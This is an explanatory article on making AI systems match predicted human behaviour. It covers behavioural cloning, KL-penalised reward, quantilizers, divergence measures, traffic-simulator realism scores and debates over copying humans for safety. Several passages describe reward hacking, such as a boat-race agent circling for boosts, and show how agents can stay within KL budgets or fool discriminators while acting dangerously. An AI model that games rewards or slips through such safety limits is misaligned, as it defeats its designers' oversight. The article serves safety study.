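# AI objectives that match predicted human behaviour, and how far they keep a system safe

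## What it means for an AI to match predicted human behaviour

Several machine learning methods tie an AI system's behaviour to a prediction of what a person would do in the same situation. For some systems, matching that prediction is the whole objective. Engineers fit a model to recordings of people doing a task, and the system acts as the model predicts a person would. Other systems pursue a separate goal, such as a high score or a quick delivery, and the prediction limits how they pursue it. Robots, self-driving cars, game-playing programs and chatbots all use one approach or the other. AI safety researchers study these methods because staying close to human behaviour might keep a capable system from causing harms that its designers failed to foresee.

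### The vocabulary, on a delivery robot

For example, some of the small wheeled robots that carry food along city pavements learn this way. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 300 hours of driving from 281 such robots while human operators steered them remotely.

The operators are the demonstrators, the people whose behaviour the robot is supposed to match. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An operator has a policy in a loose sense. When a scooter is parked across the pavement, she steers left on some days and right on others, though she could not write down the odds. The robot needs a policy that a computer can evaluate. An imitator is a learned model that predicts the demonstrator's next action and can drive the robot by acting on its predictions. If the designers then give the robot a further goal and keep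 its behaviour close to the imitator's, the imitator becomes the base policy.

That further goal usually takes the form of a reward, a number that a program computes from what the robot does and that is higher for better results. The company wants prompt deliveries that don't frighten pedestrians or damage flower beds, but nobody knows how to compute all of that. The designers therefore use a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that only approximates what they want, such as metres of progress towards the customer per minute. If the robot scores well by pushing through a bus queue, it is reward hacking, which means getting a high proxy reward in a way the designers did not want.

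Real cases are often stranger. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, describes a program for a boat-racing game that circled one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race, and simulated creatures, bred for walking speed, that grew large legs and fell over. Greater ability does not solve the problem, because a better game-player finds more of the glitches that raise its score and so may play the intended game less (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*).

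### Behavioural cloning

The simplest way to train an imitator is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as an ordinary prediction problem. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the procedure in three stages.

First, the computer records what the robot's camera shows and what the operator does at each moment, producing a long list of situations paired with actions. The list does not include the operator's reasons. The recordings by He, Liu and colleagues contain 48,508 stretches of driving and about 19.4 million video frames.

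The next step is to fit the model to the recorded pairs. The model, typically a neural network, takes a situation as input and outputs a probability for each action. For each pair, the training program finds the probability $p$ that the model gave to the action the operator took, and assigns a loss of $-\ln p$. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. The program adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss over a small batch of pairs, then moves to the next batch, going through the whole list many times. By the end, the model gives high probability to the actions operators take. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) states the objective for its delivery robot in this form.

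For a continuous quantity such as steering, a common alternative is to have the model output one value and to penalise its squared distance from the operator's. But if half the operators pass the parked scooter on the left and half on the right, the value with the smallest average squared error lies in the middle, where the scooter is. He, Liu and colleagues avoid this by sorting the recorded paths into typical manoeuvres. Their model first scores the manoeuvres and then refines the path within one of them.

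Last, the robot acts on the model's predictions. In the same system, the model predicts a path for the next four seconds from eleven consecutive camera frames, the robot sets off along it, and the camera records a new view. The robot's own actions now determine which situations it meets, which was never the case during fitting. Recordings of competent operators seldom show how to get out of trouble, as He, Ma and colleagues observe, so a robot that drifts onto the grass has few examples of how to recover. After imitation alone, the model of He, Liu and colleagues had a success rate of 42% in simulation.

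Behavioural cloning is the oldest approach to imitation learning, according to *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024), and newer work mostly uses it as a starting point before another technique improves the agent. Imitation is also used well beyond robotics. Christiano argued in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that it was already a dominant way of training machine-learning systems, though people did not describe it that way. An object-recognition system copies the people who labelled its pictures, a translation system copies translators, and a transcription system copies transcribers. He named two exceptions, reinforcement learning and game-playing programs. The distinction has since become harder to draw because chatbots combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Engineers first train a model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then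 train it further on a reward.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The agent (the system that acts) repeatedly observes the situation, takes an action and receives a reward until the episode ends. For the robot, an episode is one delivery. A training program then changes the policy to make actions that led to more total reward more likely, and the agent tries again. Nothing in this loop refers to how a person would do the job, so the agent can outperform people, but it can also hack the reward. He, Ma and colleagues decided against the method for their robot for practical reasons. It requires laborious reward design and accurate simulators, and it often produces behaviour unlike a human's.

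### Five uses of a prediction

Engineers can use a prediction of human behaviour in at least five ways that differ a good deal in how much optimisation they involve. In an invented example that applies to all of them, two pedestrians stand talking and block most of the pavement. The imitator gives a probability of 55% to waiting, 35% to passing on the street side, 9% to squeezing along the wall and 1% to pushing between the two people. The proxy reward, which counts time saved, is 0, 1, 2 and 4 for these actions respectively. We assume for now that the imitator's probabilities match what the operators would do.

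The robot can sample, drawing its action at random with the imitator's probabilities. Over many such meetings, it waits about 55% of the time and pushes through about 1% of the time. Sampling involves no search for a best action, and only the accuracy of the predictions has been optimised.

To avoid the one push in a hundred, a designer can have the robot always take the single likeliest action, which is to wait. This optimises for human likeness, weakly when there are only four actions to compare, and much more strongly when a planner searches thousands of long plans for the one the model rates most probable. The likeliest plan may not be typical. If the robot meets five such pairs of pedestrians on one trip, and the choices are independent, the likeliest plan is to wait all five times, but operators would do that on only about 5% of trips.

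Another approach trains the agent until a second model, the discriminator, cannot tell its behaviour from a person's. In the version Santana describes, the discriminator receives pairs of situation and action from operators and from the robot, and learns to estimate the probability $D$ that a pair came from an operator. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot on the reward $-\ln(1-D)$, which is 0.36 when $D$ is 0.3 and 2.3 when $D$ is 0.9. The two kinds of training alternate, ideally until the discriminator can do no better than guess. This optimises the robot's behaviour strongly, but only for what the discriminator can detect. Taylor and colleagues consider this method for a system that answers questions as a particular person would, and note that a discriminator that can judge grammar but not content will only train the system to use good grammar.

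The remaining two uses bring in a separate goal. In one, the agent maximises the reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. The usual penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For this penalty the best policy has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

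$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(a)$ is the probability that the base policy gives to action $a$, and $R(a)$ is the reward. Each action's human probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. How hard the agent optimises the goal depends on $\beta$. The robot pushes between the pedestrians 5% of the time when $\beta = 2$ and 20% of the time when $\beta = 1$.

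He, Liu and colleagues use a related method after their imitation stage. An operator watches the robot and takes over when its planned path looks unsafe or rude. Training then makes the robot more likely to choose the operator's correction than the manoeuvre it replaced, while a penalty keeps its choice of manoeuvre close to that of the imitation-trained model. Chatbots are the best-known systems trained with such a penalty. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote that all the leading language models of the time were trained by reinforcement learning with this kind of penalty, using a purely predictive model as the base policy.

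The last use is to choose from a top fraction of human behaviour. The designers rank the actions by the goal, keep the best fraction $q$ of the base policy's probability, and let the agent sample from what is left. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety research group, proposed this kind of agent and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes one built on human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. With $q = 0.1$ the robot squeezes along the wall 90% of the time and pushes through 10% of the time. A quantilizer optimises the goal up to a limit fixed in advance. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base policy, and the guarantee that Taylor proved is based on this bound. In Carey's description, the agent simply imitates at $q = 1$, and as $q$ approaches zero it takes the highest-scoring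 action that demonstrators ever take.

| How the robot chooses | Wait | Street side | Along the wall | Push between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the imitator | 55% | 35% | 9% | 1% |
| Take the likeliest action | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fool a perfect discriminator | 55% | 35% | 9% | 1% |
| Reward minus penalty, $\beta = 2$ | 38% | 40% | 17% | 5% |
| Reward minus penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 20% | 35% | 25% | 20% |
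| Sample from the top tenth | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Maximise the reward alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

### Two promises

Advocates of these objectives promise two things. One is behaviour that people can work with. Pedestrians follow unwritten rules about who yields and how close is too close, and they can walk comfortably around a robot that follows the same rules. He, Liu and colleagues call this social compliance and treat it as one of their robot's goals, alongside avoiding collisions. Advocates hope for the same benefit wherever a machine shares a task with people who have to guess its next move.

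The other promised benefit is avoiding harm, which Cohen and colleagues express as the instruction "Don't do anything I wouldn't do." If a trusted person would almost never take some disastrous action, an agent whose behaviour stays close enough to that person's will almost never take it either, even when its reward is wrong and nobody thought of that disaster in advance. Cohen and colleagues require only that the person be trusted to avoid the particular outcomes the designers fear. Taylor and colleagues consider a version with no separate reward, in which the system's only goal is to "do what a trusted human would have done", and they think this is a plausible candidate for a goal that is safe to optimise.

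An agent can keep one of the two promises without keeping the other. A robot that waits behind every obstacle never does anything an operator would not do, but it gets in the way of everyone behind it. A robot that drives like an operator on all but one trip in ten thousand is pleasant to share a pavement with, but on that one trip it may roll into traffic. Cooperation depends mostly on how the agent behaves in common situations, while safety depends more on its rare actions. Keeping either promise does not make the agent better than its demonstrators. Santana notes that human demonstrators overshoot turns and hesitate, and a faithful copy does the same.

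The discussion above assumes that the imitator is right. The guarantees are about the operator, but the robot has only a prediction of what she would do. For example, the imitator gives a 1% probability to pushing between the pedestrians. Operators may really do this once in a hundred times, or no operator may ever have done it and the model gives it a little probability because the data cannot rule it out. If the 1% is a mistake, a robot that samples from the imitator makes one bad push in a hundred. A robot that maximises the reward with a penalty of weight 1 pushes through 20% of the time whether or not the 1% is right, because the formula contains the imitator's probability and not the operator's.

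## How closeness to human behaviour is measured

To check how closely an imitator matches its operator, or to keep a robot's behaviour close to the imitator's, researchers need a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They use several, and the choice of measure can change which of two agents counts as more like a person. Some measures barely change when a rare and harmful action becomes a hundred times more common.

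### One operator and two agents

Suppose an operator steering the delivery robot over a road crossing drives normally, slowly or dangerously with the probabilities below. Agent A always drives normally. Agent B has moved a tenth of its probability from normal to dangerous driving.

| Action | Human | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Slow | 0.099 | 0 | 0.099 |
| Dangerous | 0.001 | 0 | 0.101 |

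Write $h(x)$ for the probability that the human takes action $x$, and $a(x)$ for the agent's. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event $E$:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_E |a(E)-h(E)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |a(x)-h(x)|$$

For A, the event with the largest gap is normal driving, which has probability 1 under the agent and 0.90 under the human. For B, it is dangerous driving, with probabilities of 0.101 and 0.001. The total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases. This guarantees that no event's probability is more than 0.1 higher under the agent than under the human, but B's entire increase is in dangerous driving. The measure treats a rise from 0.1% to 10.1% the same as a rise from 50% to 60%, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it restrains a reward-seeking agent poorly even when the human model is perfect.

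KL divergence compares probabilities by their ratio instead. It has two directions, and they behave very differently. Reverse KL averages over what the agent does:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{human}) = \sum_x a(x)\ln\frac{a(x)}{h(x)}$$

The sum is infinite if the agent sometimes takes an action that the human never takes. Actions that the agent never takes add nothing, so the only term for A is $\ln(1/0.9)$, or 0.105 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). For B, normal driving contributes −0.094, slow driving 0, and dangerous driving $0.101 \times \ln 101 = 0.466$, for a total of 0.372 nats.

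Cohen and colleagues interpret reverse KL as a measure of evidence. Suppose an observer watches the robot without knowing whether the human or the agent is driving it. Each action shifts the observer's odds, and reverse KL is the average shift per action, on a logarithmic scale, when the agent is driving. Starting from even odds, the observer needs about six actions to reach ten-to-one odds that B is driving rather than the human, and 22 to reach the same odds for A.

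So reverse KL penalises B's danger. It penalises omissions only slightly. A never slows down, which the human does on one crossing in ten, but this adds little to A's reverse KL. A low value also doesn't prove that an agent is safe. An agent that copied the human's proportions for the other two actions could drive dangerously on 3.9% of crossings and still have the same reverse KL as A.

Forward KL swaps the roles and averages over what the human does:

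$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{agent}) = \sum_x h(x)\ln\frac{h(x)}{a(x)}$$

Forward KL is infinite for A, because the human sometimes drives slowly and A never does. For B it is about 0.101 nats, with normal driving contributing 0.106 and dangerous driving −0.005. It therefore mostly reflects that B drives normally less often than the human, and barely reflects the dangerous driving B does instead. Forward KL would also be infinite for an agent that matched the human except that it never drove dangerously, though that agent's reverse KL is 0.001.

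Infinite values are rare in practice because neural networks seldom output a probability of exactly zero. If A assigned slow driving and dangerous driving a probability of one in a million each, its forward KL would be 1.05 nats, nearly all of it from slow driving.

Behavioural cloning makes forward KL small, because its average loss equals the forward KL plus a constant that depends only on how varied the human's behaviour is. In the example the constant is 0.331, so a perfect imitator has an average loss of 0.331 and one that behaves like B has 0.432. Because the recordings contain only what people did, the loss penalises probability the imitator gives to things people never do only indirectly, through the lower probability left for things they do. The trained imitator then serves as the reference point for restraining a goal-seeking agent, which is usually done with reverse KL instead.

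### What a discriminator estimates

The formulas above need $h(x)$, and designers have recordings of the human, not her probabilities. A discriminator trained on equal numbers of human and agent actions gets round this. If $D$ is the probability it gives to the human, its average score on action $x$ is proportional to

$$h(x)\ln D + a(x)\ln(1-D)$$

The best $D$ is where the slope is zero. Setting $h(x)/D = a(x)/(1-D)$ and rearranging gives

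$$D^*(x) = \frac{h(x)}{h(x)+a(x)}$$

Against B, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.53 for normal driving, 0.50 for slow driving and 0.0098 for dangerous driving. Dividing $D^*$ by $1-D^*$ recovers the ratio $h(x)/a(x)$, and with that ratio one can compute a whole family of distances, the f-divergences:

$$\sum_x a(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{h(x)}{a(x)}\right)$$

Here $f$ is any convex function with $f(1)=0$. Taking $f(r)=-\ln r$ gives reverse KL, $f(r)=r\ln r$ gives forward KL, and $f(r)=\tfrac12|r-1|$ gives total variation.

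The designer picks a member of the family by choosing how to turn $D$ into a reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, work through four choices for training language models. In each case, an agent that maximises the reward against an optimal discriminator is minimising a particular distance:

| Reward for an action | Distance the agent minimises | Agent A | Agent B |
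|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln\frac{D}{1-D}$ | Reverse KL | 0.105 | 0.372 |
| $-\ln(1-D)$ | One-sided Jensen–Shannon | 0.051 | 0.021 |
| $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$ | Squared Hellinger | 0.051 | 0.042 |
| $D$ | Vincze–Le Cam | 0.105 | 0.104 |

One-sided Jensen–Shannon is the KL divergence from the agent to the midpoint between agent and human. The full Jensen–Shannon divergence averages this with the KL divergence from the human to the same midpoint. Its reward, $-\ln(1-D)$, is used in Santana's version of discriminator training. By this distance, B is closer to the human than A is. The last three distances have a fixed maximum, so even a very large ratio of agent to human probability adds only a little to the sum when the action is uncommon.

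The rewards still favour normal driving over dangerous driving. With $-\ln(1-D)$, B receives 0.75 for driving normally and 0.01 for driving dangerously, so further training would correct B's behaviour, provided the discriminator has been trained on enough dangerous driving to recognise it. If an agent does something terrible once in ten thousand trips, a batch of a thousand trips has about a 90% chance of containing no example.

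Damani and colleagues chose the plain reward $D$ because it always lies between 0 and 1. Unbounded rewards make training unstable, and a reward that can go negative could penalise the model for giving correct answers. They also had to choose the discriminator's input. When given whole stories, the discriminator relied heavily on their length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. It worked better on short descriptions of plot, style and tone.

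A language model labelled 200 of the generated stories on 15 features. Each feature's distance from human writing is the total variation distance between the labels for the generated stories and those for human stories. More than half the stories from a model trained only to win comparisons had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones, so the distance for tone is at least 0.4.

### Single steps and whole episodes

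A crossing is one decision, and a trip contains many. The probability of a whole sequence of actions is the product of the step probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For policies that choose step by step, the KL divergence over an episode is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each step:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{episode}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\,|\,s_t)\big)\right]$$

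Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_0$ is the base policy and $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$. Cohen and colleagues' version also takes the worst case over what the agent might observe. Over a trip with 100 crossings, A accumulates 10.5 nats and B accumulates 37.2.

The average KL per step can be low even when one step is dangerous. Suppose an agent matches the operator on 99 crossings and drives dangerously, with certainty, on the remaining one. That single choice adds $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, to the total KL, but the average is only 0.069 nats per crossing, less than for harmless agent A. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise engineers who train language models to consider total KL rather than KL per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A limit on the total is called a KL budget. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can do with certainty something that the base policy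 does in only about one episode in 22,000.

Damani and colleagues make a related criticism. A KL penalty acts on each token, but the properties people care about belong to a whole piece of text, and a program that cheats may use almost the same tokens as an honest one. The token penalties do add up to the divergence of the whole text, but a few unlikely tokens can change what a program does while adding only a few nats to that total.

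### Actions and the situations they lead to

All these comparisons also depend on whose situations they cover. Reverse KL over an episode averages over the situations that the agent gets into, and forward KL over those that the human gets into. Some methods mix these pairings. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated cars by self-play, in which an agent learns by acting among copies of itself. They added a forward KL penalty for departing from an imitator, computed over the situations that the agent reached. Forward KL penalises added danger only lightly, as agent B illustrates, so their set-up relies on a separate reward of −1 for a collision or for leaving the road to discourage it.

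Two policies can choose almost identically in the situations the human encounters and still spend their time in different places. Suppose that an operator and an agent both let a robot drift to the kerb on 1% of steps. The two differ only at the kerb, where the operator always steers back at the next step and the agent does so only 5% of the time. Kerb situations make up about 1% of the operator's recordings, so the average total variation between their action probabilities is below 0.01. When the agent drives, however, the robot is at the kerb about 17% of the time.

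An occupancy measure captures this difference by recording how often a policy visits each situation, or each pair of situation and action. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* that an agent's expected total reward depends on its occupancy measure. An agent whose occupancy matches the human's therefore gets the same expected total reward as the human under any reward that is added up step by step, including rewards that nobody has written down.

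The discriminator derivation stays the same when occupancies replace action probabilities. A discriminator given pairs of situation and action from both drivers compares their occupancies. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, works this way. Zhou and colleagues describe its objective as a Jensen–Shannon distance between occupancies plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

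Occupancy measures don't show how events cluster. Ten dangerous crossings in one of ten trips can have the same occupancy measure as one dangerous crossing in each of the ten, although a passenger or a safety inspector would care about the difference.

### Moves predicted and metres of error

Where people choose among a few distinct moves, as in board games, the simplest practical score is the share of human moves that the model predicts. The tester shows the model recorded situations and counts how often the person made the move the model rated most likely. In the crossing example, A and B both score 90%, because normal driving is the most likely action for each, and the score does not measure the rest of their probabilities. If the tester samples the model's move instead, a perfect copy of the human matches her only 82% of the time, while A, which never varies, still scores 90%. No model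 can score higher than the share of occasions on which people make their own most common move.

This is an open-loop test. The tester compares predictions with a recording, and a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next situation, which also comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, the agent acts, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. The kerb-hugging agent above would do very well in the first kind of test and poorly in the second.

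For vehicles, a common score is average displacement error, the mean distance between the agent's position and the recorded person's position at each moment. It counts any departure from the recording as error. If the recorded driver passed a parked scooter on the left, an agent that passes on the right gets a large error, even though many drivers do the same. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) compared traffic simulators and found that the best one by the paper's own measure of realism had an average error of 3.9 metres, while a less realistic one had 2.1. Some researchers have the simulator produce several futures and count only the error of the closest one. This rewards variety but ignores the other futures, all of which could be crashes.

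Splitting the error by direction makes it more informative. Cornelisse and colleagues found that cars trained by self-play without human data were off by 13.3 metres along the direction of travel and 2.4 metres sideways. The cars mostly kept to the human's route but drove it much too fast. Closed-loop evidence is needed to tell whether a small error means good driving.

### The Waymo realism score

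Companies test self-driving software in simulated traffic, where the other road users have to behave like people. Replaying recorded traffic is not enough, because a replayed car will not give way when the software does something new. The challenge that Montali and colleagues set up in 2023 scores simulators on how closely their road users match human behaviour. The simulator receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, in closed loop, with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Each scene has only one real future, so the score measures how much probability the simulator gave it.

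The evaluator extracts nine features, such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road, instead of computing the probability of whole trajectories. For each feature, it builds a histogram from the 32 simulated futures, looks up the probability of the recorded values, and averages the logarithms of these probabilities over time. The exponential of that average is the feature's score, and the total is a weighted mean of the feature scores. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the 2025 version adds a check for running red lights.

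In the 2023 results, random movement scored 0.155, driving straight at constant speed scored 0.287, and the best entry scored 0.645. Copying the real future 32 times scored only 0.722, because the histogram pools all the time steps. The speeds of a car accelerating from rest fall into many bins, so each speed gets a modest probability even in a perfect copy.

Scoring the human's behaviour by the probability that the agent gave it is another form of forward KL, so it also does little to penalise an agent that occasionally does things humans don't do. If B's dangerous driving causes a collision in 10.1% of simulated futures and the recording contains none, the collision feature scores 0.899. Cornelisse reports in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that collisions now carry a quarter of the total weight, so this hundredfold rise in the collision rate directly lowers the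 total by only about 0.025.

She also tested the score by adding artificial collisions to copies of recorded driving. Adding one collision to each of the 32 futures cut the total from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding collisions at every moment of a single future barely changed it, because the evaluator records only whether a future contains a collision. The score also doesn't reflect timing, so hard acceleration early in a scene can score the same as hard acceleration late in the scene.

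Another problem is that errors in the recordings can lower a safe driver's score. Cornelisse sampled 5,000 scenes and found that 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. She thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling mistakes. A simulated driver that copied the recordings but never crashed or left the road scored 0.72, which would have put it 35th of 36 on the public leaderboard. This ranking is rough because her scenes came from the training data and the leaderboard uses other scenes. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes the same effect in a single scene, where measurement noise made the recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road and every simulated car lost marks for avoiding the edge.

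A model can also score higher and drive worse. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, an imitation model scored 0.755 and caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. Their self-play agent, held close to an imitator trained on 30 minutes of human driving, scored 0.725 and caused collisions in 0.7%. The official evaluator scores only selected road users, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) also counts abnormal events across everything that moves.

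Cornelisse would take collisions out of the realism score and treat avoiding them as a fixed requirement. Montali and colleagues have a reason to keep them in, since real drivers get distracted and a simulator in which nobody makes mistakes would make the software being tested look better than it is. The right treatment depends on what the imitation is for. A simulated road user should make mistakes about as often as people do, but a delivery robot that imitates its operator should not reproduce the one crossing in a thousand that the operator makes dangerously.

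## The case for copying a person, and what copying leaves undefined

Sampling from an imitator can steer a delivery robot, and some researchers have also considered it as a general design for safe AI. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls such a system a copycat. It predicts what its user would do in its situation and does that. In *Against mimicry*, hosted on the wiki Arbital with other posts from his blog on AI control, he defends the idea against some obvious complaints and then argues that it is seriously flawed.

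### What the copycat promises

The copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it won't carry out an elaborate plan to seize power unless its user would do so in its place. Christiano likes this argument because it is simple and rules out most catastrophes. The copycat also has no reward that could be wrong.

Copying a user is only as safe as the user. One participant in the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people, and therefore their imitations, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. The case for copying also assumes that a very capable imitator has no dangerous aims of its own. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend this assumption against six earlier arguments.

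If a robot has wheels instead of hands, it isn't obvious what a person would do "in the AI's situation". Christiano proposes that the user operate the AI's own controls remotely, so that her outputs have the same format as the AI's. The AI then learns to predict those outputs.

The user may know things the AI doesn't. Christiano expects the prediction problem to account for this, because the AI can predict her behaviour from its own sensor readings. This gives sensible probabilities, but the AI can still do things she would never do. Suppose she can hear the beep of a crossing signal, but the robot has no microphone. She sets off at 30% of the moments she spends at the kerb, always during the beep. If the camera shows nothing relevant, a perfect prediction is a 30% chance of setting off at every moment. A robot that samples from this prediction will sometimes set off when there is no beep.

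Another objection is that people do many tasks badly. Control software already moves robots in ways that a person with a joystick could not. Christiano suggests copying a person who has help from an AI. One AI might handle basic motions while the person combines them, and a second AI then learns to copy what the two do together. In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, he extends this to a person with several AI assistants trained in the same way, which in principle could make the copy perform much better than a human. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a related method that builds a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones. Using assistants weakens the promise, though, because the copy does what the user would do with their help, and any bad advice they give her can end up in the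 demonstrations.

Michael Cohen, who started the *Just Imitate Humans?* discussion, hopes to get more out of unassisted people by running very many imitations of them, much faster than a human thinks.

Predicting a person may also seem a roundabout way to solve a problem. Christiano replies that a predictor can use ordinary AI tools, such as a planning algorithm to predict which plan the person will follow. Taylor and colleagues are less sure, because imitating an engineer who is designing a new type of jet engine might require a detailed psychological model of her, and building that model might be much harder than training a system to do the engineering.

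Cohen thinks imitating people and pursuing goals are about equally hard for a system with broad abilities, because a goal-seeking agent has to model people and an imitator has to model what people know about the world. Another participant answered that the goal-seeking agent can ignore human quirks that don't affect its goal, while the imitator has to spend effort reproducing them. Cohen agreed that learning from reward takes far less data and intelligence than imitation for chess, and somewhat less for driving. If that is right, developers have a reason to choose the less restrained, goal-seeking system for many jobs, even if copying is safer.

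### The robot that copies only the failures

Christiano's main objection is that a machine usually can't match a person exactly, and the instruction to copy the person doesn't determine what it should do instead. Suppose a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds on 95% of trials, and on the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the person. We would like the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but Christiano claims that by many natural definitions, the best imitation is to fail every time.

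We can check his claim with the measures from the previous section. The table compares a robot that always fails, one that fails as often as the person and otherwise stacks slowly, and one that always stacks slowly. KL and Jensen–Shannon values are in nats.

| Measure | Always fails | Fails 5%, slow 95% | Always slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 3.00 | infinite | infinite |
| Forward KL | infinite | infinite | infinite |
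| Total variation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| One-sided Jensen–Shannon | 0.644 | 0.659 | 0.693 |

Reverse KL fully supports Christiano. A robot that always fails has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3 nats, while even one slow success in a million trials makes the divergence infinite, because the person never stacks slowly. Forward KL can't rank the robots, because none of them ever stacks quickly and so it is infinite for all of them.

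He also says that always failing gives the robot the best chance of matching the person. This is true if we compare independent trials. The two would match 5% of the time if the robot always fails, 0.25% of the time if it fails at the human rate, and never if it always stacks slowly.

His remaining claim, that failure makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the person, depends on the test. An observer who sees one trial and starts from even odds can guess correctly 97.5% of the time against either robot that sometimes fails, so the two tie on total variation. A discriminator with the reward $-\ln(1-D)$ favours constant failure, because a slow stack gets no reward and a failure gets a little.

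None of these measures gives a better score to the robot that always succeeds. They give no credit for a slow stack because the person's probability of making one is zero, the same as her probability of throwing the blocks at someone. If designers recorded only whether the blocks end up stacked, the robot that fails 5% of the time would be a perfect match, but so would one that succeeded equally often and broke the table. Designers have to decide which differences matter because they can't learn this from the demonstrations.

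The robot that always fails is still doing only what the person sometimes does, but it fails twenty times as often as she does. This is harmless with blocks. But if an operator abandons one in twenty road crossings halfway, a robot that can copy only that part of her behaviour will stop in the road on every trip.

Christiano concludes that real imitators offer no guarantee like "the agent won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that we don't want one, because the right behaviour may be something the person never does. He considers it sensible to fall back on maximisation. The system could infer what the person is trying to achieve and pursue that, or maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. Both options bring back a score that may be wrong, which copying was meant to avoid.

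### Whether better prediction solves the problem

Cohen doesn't see why a good approximation of ideal sequence prediction would fail to do what we want. An ideal predictor starts with many hypotheses about how a person acts and reweights them by Bayes' rule as it observes her, which in effect minimises forward KL. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen accepts that an imitator with too little data, or a poor approximation, could fail as in the blocks example. Otherwise, he says, it will learn every human ability that it is capable of learning. He regards the complaint that we want the robot to just solve the task as a wish for safe AI in general. If someone could show that a more capable method was safe, it would be better than imitation.

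Under forward KL alone, the robot's best available policy is still to fail. To keep the divergence finite, suppose the robot manages a quick stack once in a million trials and can divide the remaining probability freely. If it fails on all the other trials, forward KL is 12.93 nats. If it fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly, forward KL rises to 13.08 nats, because the person's record includes failures but no slow stacks.

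Cohen's argument is more convincing when the imitator predicts small actions instead of whole outcomes. He proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer and treating their keystrokes as the actions. An imitator can press any key that a person can. Similarly, if a person stacks blocks by controlling the robot's own arm remotely, the arm can't be what makes the robot slower than her.

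Suppose a quick stack takes 30 commands and any wrong command topples the pile. An imitator that gets each command right with probability 0.9 completes 4% of its attempts. At 0.999, it completes 97%. These failures come from imprecision, which more data may fix.

More data won't help if the task needs a skill the imitator cannot learn and the recordings contain no slow method it could learn instead. Christiano expects this to be common. He thinks even machines that are superhuman in many respects may fall short of people in others, and that most realistic systems won't exactly match human performance in any rich domain. The disagreement is therefore largely about how closely future imitators can match people.

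### Meeting halfway

Christiano's partial solution, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is for the person to do the task in a way the machine can copy. The procedure involves Hugh, the human overseer; Arthur, the AI system learning the task; and Eva, another AI system that acts as a discriminator.

1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task, for example writing an explanatory document of a given quality.
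2. Eva guesses which attempt is Hugh's. A correct guess gives Eva a payoff of 1 and Arthur −1, and a wrong guess reverses these.
3. Training makes Eva better at guessing and makes Arthur's attempts look more like Hugh's. Hugh changes his method to look more like Arthur, but he must always complete the task.
4. The players repeat this until Eva can't tell the two apart, or until Hugh or Arthur can't get any closer to the other.

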